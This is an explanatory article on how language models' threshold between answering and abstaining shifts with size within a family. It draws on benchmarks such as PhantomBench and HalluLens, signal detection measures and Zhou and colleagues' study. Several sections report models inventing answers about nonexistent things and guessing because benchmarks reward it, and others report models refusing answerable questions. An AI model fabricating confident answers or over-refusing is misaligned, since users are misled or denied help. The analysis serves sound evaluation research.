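# How the threshold between answering and abstaining changes with model size within one family

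## Answering, abstaining and how each is scored

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Developers usually release models of several sizes together under one name, as a model family. When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model can answer anyway or abstain by declining, saying that it does not know, or asking for clarification. Larger models learn more, but researchers disagree about whether they also abstain less often when they should, and why.

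For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up about 62,000 names, including the "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining pieces of real names and terms. They then asked models of several sizes about such inventions. Two of the models were the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions (14B and 32B) of Qwen 3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When a question asked for a date, such as when the strike began, the 14B model abstained nine times in ten, while the 32B model gave a date a third of the time. So on nearly a quarter of these questions, at minimum, the 14B model abstained and the 32B model invented a date. The smallest Qwen 3 model tested, at 1.7B, invented dates about as often as the 32B model, so the tendency to invent dates does not simply increase with model size.

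### Three outcomes and the rates built from them

A response to a factual question is correct, wrong or an abstention. Many tests merge the last two into "not correct", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows what that hides. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model got 24% right and its gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so by accuracy they are near equals. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. (The two come from different releases, so the contrast is no evidence about size.)

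Studies define the three categories slightly differently. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, count any response without an answer as "avoidant", including refusals on ethical grounds and text that drifts off topic. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes reach their length limit and return nothing. One MiniMax model did so on 28 of 361 prompts in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test built largely from coding requests that nobody could fulfil. That study includes empty responses in its main results as a separate kind of failure, whereas Jung and Gonen exclude unfinished responses.

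Write C, W and A for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, (C + W) / (C + W + A). Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, W / (C + W). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, W / (W + A). Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, supply the figures for a worked case. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and ran three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on them. Converted to counts per thousand questions, the results are these:

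| Llama 3.1 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 87 | 82 | 831 | 17% | 48% | 9% |
| 70B | 301 | 179 | 520 | 48% | 37% | 26% |
| 405B | 316 | 116 | 568 | 43% | 27% | 17% |

Between 8B and 70B, selective risk falls while the hallucination rate nearly triples. The 70B model's answers are more reliable, but when it lacks the correct answer, it is more likely than the 8B model to give a wrong one instead of abstaining. Part of the rise comes from a smaller denominator, because the 70B model failed to answer 699 questions correctly, compared with 913 for the 8B model. The two hallucination rates therefore describe different sets of questions. The 405B model improves on the 70B model by both measures and abstains slightly more often.

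Which of the two smaller models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per thousand questions, the 70B model gives 214 more correct answers than the 8B model and 97 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the 70B model scores 122 and the 8B model scores 5. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also tries a penalty of three points per error. Under that rule the 8B model would score −159 and the 70B model −236, and a model that always abstained would score higher than both, with zero. The 8B model scores higher than the 70B model once the penalty exceeds about 2.2 points.

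The ranking of current models also depends on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual benchmark revised in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

Sources define "hallucination rate" differently. Artificial Analysis computes it as W / (W + A), with a small category of partial answers added to the denominator. Bang and colleagues use the term for selective risk, and Jung and Gonen use it for the share of all responses that do not abstain. Jung and Gonen's definition causes no problem on questions about invented things, where C is zero and the share of non-abstentions equals W / (W + A). Selective risk is useless on those questions because it is 100% for any model that answers even once.

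### Calibration and the risk–coverage curve

Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer either by using the probability the model assigns to it or by prompting the model for a percentage. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct.

A model can be well calibrated and still have no way to choose which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets half a test right and attaches 50% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose another model also gets half right, but attaches 90% to each correct answer and 80% to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, yet a cut-off at 85% would remove every error. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) explain in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that calibration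 concerns the absolute confidence values, while choosing what to answer depends only on whether correct answers rank above wrong ones. The absolute values start to matter when the cut-off has a fixed meaning. Under the rule "answer if you are more likely right than wrong", the overconfident model would answer everything, because its confidence is always above 50%.

To draw a risk–coverage curve, researchers have the model answer every question, rank the answers by confidence, and gradually lower the confidence cut-off from the top. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, write the rule using an uncertainty score s(x) for a question x. The model answers if s(x) ≤ τ and otherwise abstains. Each value of τ gives one coverage and one selective risk. Risk usually grows with coverage because the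 answers added later are less reliable.

Kamath and colleagues measured how much the ranking matters. They trained a small question-answering model on one dataset and tested it on an even mix of that dataset and an unfamiliar one. Using its own probabilities as confidence, the model could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers right. A second program, trained to predict the model's mistakes, raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy by ranking the same answers better. A perfect ranking of those answers would have reached 75%.

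A deployed chatbot normally shows only one point on its risk-coverage curve, set by its training. In the Llama counts, the 8B model has 17% coverage at 48% risk, and the 70B model has 48% coverage at 37% risk. If the 8B model had lowered its cut-off until it answered 48% of the questions, its risk would almost certainly have gone up, so the 70B model is on a better curve. These two points are not enough to tell whether the 70B model also has a lower cut-off, because a model that knows more has more questions above any given cut-off and will answer more of them even if the cut-off stays the same. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, using d′ for how well a model tells the cases apart and the criterion for where it draws the line.

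A model can answer about the right share of questions and still misjudge which ones it can answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen 3 model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right.

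### Questions with answers and questions without

SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and the Wikipedia set in *HalluLens* consist of hard questions that have answers. A model should answer if it has learned the fact and abstain otherwise, so abstentions ought to fall as models grow and learn more facts.

Other tests use questions that nobody could answer, either because the subject does not exist or because the supplied text leaves out the necessary information. Abstaining is then correct at every model size, so a fall in abstention means more wrong answers. Bang and colleagues wrote part of their benchmark this way, inventing names by mixing words from real species and medicine names. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more controlled method. It replaces the one key name in a real question with a fictional name of the same type and changes nothing else.

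The wording of such questions strongly affects how often a model abstains. The 32B Qwen 3 model failed to abstain 8% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked directly whether an invented entity existed, and 43% of the time when they asked where it was located or took place. The model could evidently identify many of these names as invented, but still answered questions that assumed they were real.

A test needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets full marks. In *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of the invented names, but it also refused 83% of the answerable questions, so its low acceptance rate is weak evidence that it could tell which names were invented. The Qwen 2.5 family provides better evidence of that ability. Between its 7B and 14B models, acceptance of invented names fell from 49% to 30%, while refusals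 of answerable questions rose only from 14% to 16%.

Across eight models and several question types, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Invented names can therefore serve as a rough substitute for obscure facts. However, the correlation mostly compares models from different families, so it provides little evidence about what happens as one family grows.

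### What a comparison by size holds fixed

Comparing models within one family removes many differences other than size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the six standard Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, have similar architectures, use the same tokenizer and share a pretraining programme of about 36 trillion tokens.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, differed between the models. Alibaba put its flagship Qwen 3 models, including the 32B, through four stages that include reinforcement learning. It trained the models of 14B and below by distillation instead, which means they learned to imitate the outputs of larger models. The jump in invented dates, from 10% to 33%, occurs between 14B and 32B, where both size and training method change, so the experiment cannot show which caused it.

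Models in one family can also differ in how much text they were pretrained on. Zhou and colleagues list the two smaller models in Meta's original LLaMA family at 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones at 1.4 trillion.

Release date is an easily overlooked confound because the model names look alike. Jung and Gonen compare Llama 3.1 at 8B with Llama 3.3 at 70B and report that the larger model invents far more. But Bang and colleagues tested both releases at 70B, and the later one answered much more freely. It refused 20% of answerable questions, down from 52%, and accepted invented names 41% of the time, up from 24%.

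Reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, can matter as much. In *PhantomBench*, raising it from low to medium on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B cut the rate of invented dates from 56% to 38% among finished responses, with no change to the model's parameters. For this reason, Artificial Analysis lists the same model separately at each effort level.

Closed models often can't be compared by size because their parameter counts aren't public. Zhou and colleagues left GPT-4's size blank and could only infer GPT-3.5-turbo's. Artificial Analysis plots its results against parameter counts only for open-weight models.

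The cleanest comparison of sizes is probably between gpt-oss 20B and 120B, which share a family and a training recipe. In *Refusing the Impossible*, both models showed the same mix of behaviours, most often confident fabrication, despite the sixfold difference in parameters. This result covers only one pair of models and one kind of task.

There are three competing views of how model size affects abstention. Zhou and colleagues argue that as developers make models larger and tune them to follow instructions, the models give wrong answers where they would previously have abstained. Others hold that larger models are better judges of what they know, so when they abstain less, it is mainly because they can answer more questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues emphasize incentives. They argue that models of any size end up guessing because most benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than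 an error, and developers select models by their benchmark scores.

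## How signal detection theory separates knowledge from willingness to answer

Researchers need to measure how well a model distinguishes questions it should answer from those it should not, separately from how readily it answers, because an accuracy score mixes the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with When2Call, which tests whether a model uses a software tool only when the request requires one. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy on it, 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. To improve, gemma-2-9b would have to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

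Signal detection theory, the source of d′ and the criterion, grew out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s.

### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* begins with an observer on a foggy street who must judge whether a person is approaching. Faint footsteps and a blurred outline combine into a single amount of evidence. There is more evidence on average when someone is there, but the amount varies, so an empty street sometimes produces more than an occupied one. The observer picks a cut-off and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds it.

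For abstention, the evidence is a model's doubt about a request. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for models that carry out tasks with software tools, contains matched pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task is to find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The second omits the booking number, and several emails in the inbox would fit, so the model should ask which one the user means. Suppose every task produces some amount of doubt. Over many tasks, the amounts form two bell curves, one for tasks the model should carry out and another, centred higher, for tasks where it should abstain. The curves overlap because some faulty requests look normal and some valid ones look odd. The model abstains when its doubt exceeds a cut-off.

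The hit rate, H, is the share of should-abstain cases on which the model abstains. The remaining share, 1 − H, consists of false commitments, in which the model answers. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of should-answer cases on which the model abstains. These are false abstentions.

The function z converts these proportions into distances. On a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(q) is the point that has a share q of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Now give both doubt curves a standard deviation of 1, centre the should-answer curve on 0 and the should-abstain curve on d′, and put the cut-off at k. The share of the should-answer curve above k is F, which means that z(F) = −k. In the same way, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives discrimination, the distance between the two curves:

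d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the cut-off lies above the midpoint. The model then abstains only when its doubt is high, so it leans toward answering.

An encyclopedia article by Wixted (2026), also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example in which two people have the same d′ but different accuracy. They study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from among 25 new ones. The first person calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old", and gets 84% right overall. The second calls 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones "old", and gets 74% right. The first person has the better memory by percentage correct, but both have a d′ of 2. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the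 second. If "old" is replaced with "abstain", the second person corresponds to a model that abstains on nearly every question it should and on half of those it could have answered. Such a model discriminates as well as one that matches the first person, but it is far too cautious.

Published values of c are not always comparable because papers use different conventions. *AgentAbstain* counts a correct abstention as the hit, whereas Dong and colleagues count a correct action, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the no-signal curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves. In Landy's example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 without one, which gives a d′ of 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, the same criterion is −0.20.

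Even with one convention, c is hard to compare across tests. Dong and colleagues point out that its zero depends on the mix of examples in each benchmark. Suppose a model always abstains when its doubt exceeds 1, and should-answer questions centre on 0. If a test's should-abstain questions are subtle and centre on 1, c is +0.5. If they are blatant and centre on 3, c is −0.5. The sign changes because c is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, which moves from 0.5 to 1.5 while the model's cut-off stays at 1.

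The same thing can happen within one test as models grow. If the should-abstain questions raise more doubt in a larger model, the curve for those questions moves up, and so does the midpoint. The larger model's c would then fall even if it abstained at the same level of doubt as the smaller model.

Dong and colleagues try to give the evidence scale a fixed zero by computing the evidence themselves. Each question in their test, FLIPACT, describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, with negative scores for tools that make things worse. A score of zero therefore means the same thing for every model. The researchers then fit a curve to how often a model says yes at each score. The curve's steepness measures discrimination, and the score at which it crosses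 50% is the criterion. However, this criterion tracks c divided by d′ almost perfectly (r = 0.999), so it also moves toward zero when a model's discrimination improves and its c stays the same.

### Sorting a model's own right and wrong answers

To use these formulas, researchers must know in advance which cases call for abstention, as they do with invented names and missing booking numbers. On hard questions that have answers, the cases that call for abstention differ from model to model. Researchers therefore use a second-order version of the theory, in which the model answers every question and they measure how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

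For any confidence cut-off, some share of the right answers and some share of the wrong answers lie above it. Plotting one share against the other for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is a common measure of metacognitive sensitivity. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

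The area covers every cut-off, so it does not depend on which one a model uses. *The future of metacognition research* notes that it does depend on how well the model performs the task. *How to measure metacognition* explains why with an extreme case. Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice task will be right half the time by luck, so they could not use confidence to tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones. A low score for metacognitive sensitivity may therefore reflect a hard task rather than poor self-knowledge.

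Maniscalco and Lau designed a measure called meta-d′ to correct for this. In Landy's account, an observer first judges whether a noisy picture contains a face and then reports high or low confidence. The face judgements give an ordinary d′. For any value of d′, the theory predicts how well confidence would sort right from wrong judgements if the observer used all the available evidence. Meta-d′ is the value whose prediction matches the confidence reports that the observer really gave. Dividing it by the ordinary d′ gives the M-ratio:

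M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An observer with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an M-ratio of 0.7. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the judgement, and a lower ratio means that it reflects only part of that information. A ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information that was not used in the judgement.

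*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach for AI systems "whenever possible", but most factual tests don't allow it. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that meta-d′ requires a choice between two options, whereas a model answering an open question produces one of countless possible answers. This leaves no ordinary d′ to divide by. If a researcher treats "right" and "wrong" as the two options, both halves of the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the result stays near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli published such ratios in an earlier version of the paper and later replaced them.

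The replacement comes from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here I is mutual information, and H is entropy, not the hit rate. The measure is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and it requires neither bell-shaped distributions nor a two-way choice. It measures how informative confidence is, but not how high confidence must be before a model answers.

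### The threshold a scoring rule recommends

How much confidence a model should require depends on what an error costs. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is q can expect this score from answering:

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns this into q − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q exceeds t. With t = 0.5, the penalty is one point, and the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The three-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues tried corresponds to t = 0.75, and a nine-point penalty corresponds to t = 0.9. With no penalty, t is 0, and the model should always guess.

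Terven and colleagues use the same rule on a different scale. They award 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so at t = 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. On either scale, a model's total score is positive only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds t.

The rule is usually named after C. K. Chow, who described the best trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* presents Chow's model as one that assigns penalties to both errors and abstentions. Under this model, a system should abstain when the expected penalty for answering is greater than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for an abstention, the system should answer when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

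Chow's rule assumes that the system's probability estimates are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors.

The threshold t comes from the scoring rule. A model has its own threshold, τ, and answers when its estimated chance of being right is above τ. The two may not match, especially since most questions put to a chatbot come with no stated penalty.

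### What happens when a model learns more

The following example uses made-up numbers. A model would get a share p of a set of questions right if it had to answer them all. For each question, the model has some evidence that its answer is right. The strength of that evidence follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 1.5 for questions the model would get right and on 0 for questions it would get wrong. From here on, d′ means the distance between the centres of these two curves, which is 1.5 here and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86.

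A calibrated model combines the evidence, e, with its overall success rate. The ratio of the heights of the two curves at e is exp(d′e − d′²/2). By Bayes' rule, the odds of being right are that ratio times p/(1 − p). Writing logit q for the logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q), the model's chance of being right, q, satisfies

logit q = logit p + d′e − d′²/2

The model answers when q exceeds τ. Solving for e gives the evidence it needs:

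e > d′/2 + [logit τ − logit p]/d′

Landy derives this standard formula for an observer who knows how common signals are and what each outcome is worth. Here p is the frequency of signals, and the payoffs determine τ.

At τ = 0.5, a small model that would get 30% of the questions right needs evidence above 1.31 to answer. It therefore answers 57% of the questions it would get right and 9% of those it would get wrong. A larger model that would get 60% right, with the same d′ and τ, needs evidence above only 0.48. The first two rows of the table show the outcomes for these two models, and the other two rows change the larger model's threshold or its confidence.

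| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.30, τ = 0.5, calibrated | 17% | 7% | 76% | 28% | 8% |
| p = 0.60, τ = 0.5, calibrated | 51% | 13% | 37% | 20% | 26% |
| p = 0.60, τ = 0.3, calibrated | 57% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 49% |
| p = 0.60, τ = 0.5, overconfident | 57% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 49% |

Between the first two rows, the hallucination rate more than triples, although only knowledge increases and calibration, discrimination and the probability threshold stay the same. Part of the rise comes from the smaller denominator, as with the Llama 3.1 models, but the larger model also gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Because it is right more often overall, the same evidence implies a higher chance of being right, so it can reasonably answer on weaker evidence. It therefore answers 32% of the questions it would get wrong,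 compared with 9% for the small model.

The same pattern between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B therefore does not prove that the larger model is more reckless or less well calibrated, though it does not rule out either.

The criterion c can mislead in the same way. If a hit means abstaining on a question the model would have answered wrongly, c in this example equals [logit p − logit τ]/d′. It rises from −0.56 for the small model to +0.27 for the larger one, which suggests a shift from a bias toward abstaining to a bias toward answering, even though the probability threshold τ is 50% for both. A change in c is evidence of a change in τ only after accounting for the larger model's greater knowledge.

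Tests that use invented names don't fully avoid this problem. Suppose invented names produce the same evidence as ordinary questions that the model would get wrong, and the model treats them like any other question. The small model would then accept 9% of the invented names and the larger one 32%. Both would apply a 50% threshold calibrated for ordinary questions, where the larger model's higher confidence is justified. When every name is fictional, that higher confidence leads the larger model to invent more answers.

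The example holds d′ at 1.5, which may underestimate larger models. A model that learns more may also get better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't, which would move the two curves further apart. To keep the hallucination rate at 8% while p rises from 0.30 to 0.60, d′ would have to double to 3. The larger model would then answer 57% of questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and abstain on 40%. With a smaller increase in d′, the hallucination rate can still rise.

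### Why counts cannot separate overconfidence from a low threshold

In the third row of the table, the larger model lowers its threshold to 0.3, so it answers whenever it has better than a 30% chance of being right. It gives 6 more correct answers and 9 more wrong ones per hundred questions, and its hallucination rate rises to 49%. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the extra answers lower the score. If an error loses only three-sevenths of a point, the penalty for t = 0.3, they raise it.

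The model in the last row keeps its threshold at 0.5 but is overconfident. Its estimates are too high by a constant amount on the logit scale, so it reports 50% confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time and would report about 78% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. It answers the same questions as the model in the third row, with identical outcomes.

The formula shows why. If a model overstates its log-odds by an amount b, it answers when the evidence exceeds

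d′/2 + [(logit τ − b) − logit p]/d′

The threshold τ and the overconfidence b affect the counts only through the difference logit τ − b. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces this difference by about 0.85, and so does raising b from 0 to 0.85. Asking more questions would make the counts more precise, but it could not show whether a model has a lower threshold or is overconfident.

Experiments on people run into a similar ambiguity. Landy notes that an experimenter can estimate only d′ and a criterion from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Someone who often says "yes" may expect many signals, or may mind missing a signal more than raising a false alarm. Even when experimenters announce the odds and the payoffs, people usually shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. They may be working with distorted probabilities, or they may be choosing well with evidence whose noise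 does not follow a bell curve.

In the example, measuring confidence separately can show which model has a low threshold and which is overconfident. The model with the low threshold gives some answers at about 30% confidence, and about 30% of those are right. The overconfident model never answers with less than 50% confidence, but only about 30% of its least confident answers are right. If both had to answer every question, each would get 60% right, but the low-threshold model's confidence would average 60% and the overconfident model's about 72%. Correcting the overconfident model's probabilities would raise its effective threshold to 50%. The other model's probabilities are already correct, so only raising its threshold would help.

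A measure of the model's confidence has to capture the estimate that determines whether it answers. A percentage that the model states when prompted may come from a different process, in which case good calibration of the stated percentages would not show that the model uses them to decide whether to answer.

Counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions also do not separate knowledge from discrimination. The three shares add up to 100%, so they supply only two independent numbers, while the simplest signal detection model has three unknowns: p, d′ and τ. A model that would get 80% of the questions right, but abstains on a random 37% of them, would produce almost exactly the same 51% correct and 13% wrong as the model in the second row of the table. It would have far more knowledge but no ability to discriminate between questions it should answer and questions it should skip. A researcher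 can distinguish the two models by making each answer the questions it skipped. The random abstainer would get 80% of those right, and the model in the table only 25%.

### Limits of the measurements

The formulas for d′ and c assume that both bell curves have the same width. If they don't, a change in caution can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose the evidence for would-be-right answers has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25, while the evidence for would-be-wrong answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a model answers whenever the evidence exceeds 0, the formula gives a d′ of 1.2. If the model raises its cut-off to 2, the formula gives 1.6, although the evidence is no better.

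Language models do show such differences in width. Cacioli tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as confidence. The ratio of the width for wrong answers to the width for right ones ranged from 0.78 for a Mistral model, close to the 0.8 in the example above, to 1.18 for a base version of Llama 3. Equal widths would give 1. With enough points on the ROC curve, researchers can estimate this ratio and use a version of d′ that accounts for it. The AUROC requires no assumptions about the shape of the confidence distributions.

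Most abstention tests yield only one point per model, which is not enough to tell whether the widths are equal. Psychologists get more points by asking people to rate their confidence, since five levels of confidence give four cut-offs. Another way is to change the observer's caution and test again. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does this for refusals of unsafe requests. It runs each model under several system prompts (standing instructions), treats each prompt as one point, and averages the resulting d′ values.

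This works best if a prompt changes only the criterion, and that isn't guaranteed. In *AgentAbstain*, a detailed cautionary prompt also raised d′ in two of the three models tested. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, has a similar problem. Cacioli found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) that changing it affects the model's answers as well as its caution.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a separate problem because their z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each of the four counts, so 25 hits out of 25 become 25.5 out of 26. The corrected value depends on the size of the test, so a perfect hit rate gives a z of 2.1 with 25 questions and 2.9 with 250. For a model that refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing, much of the measured d′ may come from this correction.

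The criterion also reflects any tendency that affects the response, even one unrelated to caution. Dong and colleagues checked for one such tendency by rewording their questions so that "no" meant acting. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no".

Grading errors can distort every measure at once. An automatic grader that Cacioli used missed correct answers in longer sentences. Compared with human judgements, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, a difference that arose because some models were wordier. The first versions of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. After the correction, that relationship weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other. Comparisons by size could have the same error, because models of different sizes may also differ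 in how much they write.

The M-ratio has weaknesses even on the two-choice tasks for which it was designed. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, simulated observers under six accounts of how confidence arises. The M-ratio was unaffected by task performance, the judgement criterion and the confidence criteria under only one account. Under the other five, it varied with all three in at least some settings, by amounts ranging from negligible to very large. A difference in M-ratio between two model sizes could therefore come from a shift in their criteria, which researchers want to separate from self-knowledge.

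Data from people are more reassuring, though limited. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures. The M-ratio fell slightly as tasks became easier and rose somewhat when people reported higher confidence overall. In the one dataset where experimenters shifted people's criterion, the shift had no significant effect on any measure. However, that dataset covered only ten people, who chose between two levels of confidence. Even with 400 trials per estimate, the M-ratio's reliability across days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

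## The view that larger models replace abstention with wrong answers

The main evidence for this view is a study that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2024. The study is now dated, since its newest models are from 2023 and it covers no reasoning models.

Its argument starts from what users can predict. Early language models failed at sums as easy as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people who had seen this had little reason to check the answer to "Add 3913 and 92", which a model might still get wrong. Abstaining would at least warn the user. The researchers ask why a model gives a wrong answer to a 100-digit sum instead of replying, "I'm afraid I can't do that".

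### Thirty-two models on five tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI's GPT line, ten from Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2, and twelve from the BigScience collaboration's open BLOOM project. They call a model "raw" if it was trained only to predict text. The raw models included GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and BLOOM at six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion. The others were "shaped up": developers had trained them further to follow instructions, often using human feedback, and in some cases filtered their output. The GPT models came out between 2020 and 2023, so comparing the first with the last mixes the effect of size with the effects of release date and training method.

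| Task | What the model had to do | Example | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | "ngiotuq" | 50 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within some distance of another | Within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | The speed of light in moving glass | 72 |
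| Transformations | Reformat or edit some supplied information | Extract the domain from an email address | 39 |

The difficulty rating is the percentage of people expected to fail. For most tasks, the researchers asked people how hard the questions seemed and found the feature that best matched their replies, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They then converted that feature to a scale from 0 to 100. Most participants were not experts, so the ratings for some tasks are high.

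The researchers asked the models every question in 15 different wordings. This produced about 4.2 million responses, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

### What replaced the avoidant responses

As the models became larger and more heavily tuned, they gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because avoidant responses fell faster than correct answers rose. In the GPT line, avoidance fell steeply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a tuned 175B model from 2022. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

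Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA 2 models exist in both raw and tuned versions with the same pretraining, which helps separate the effects of tuning and scale. Zhou and colleagues plotted these models, and others with known compute figures, against training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. The tuned models avoided far fewer questions than the raw ones and got far more wrong. Wrong answers also increased considerably with compute among the raw models. Among the tuned models, correct answers increased with compute, but wrong answers did not decrease.

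The researchers summarize the trend with a measure they call ultracrepidarianism, after an old word for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. It is the same as the hallucination rate, W / (W + A), and it rose sharply.

Wrong answers became more common as questions got harder, but avoidance mostly did not, and its few correlations with difficulty were weak. If the models had been abstaining because they lacked the answer, they should have abstained more on harder questions. Even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on any task, once scores on the science questions were adjusted for lucky guesses.

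In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people would catch the errors. Participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. Participants made this mistake rarely enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Elsewhere they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people recognize as hard. This finding is central to the researchers' case, because a wrong answer does less harm if the user notices it. The participants were mostly non-experts, though, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry.

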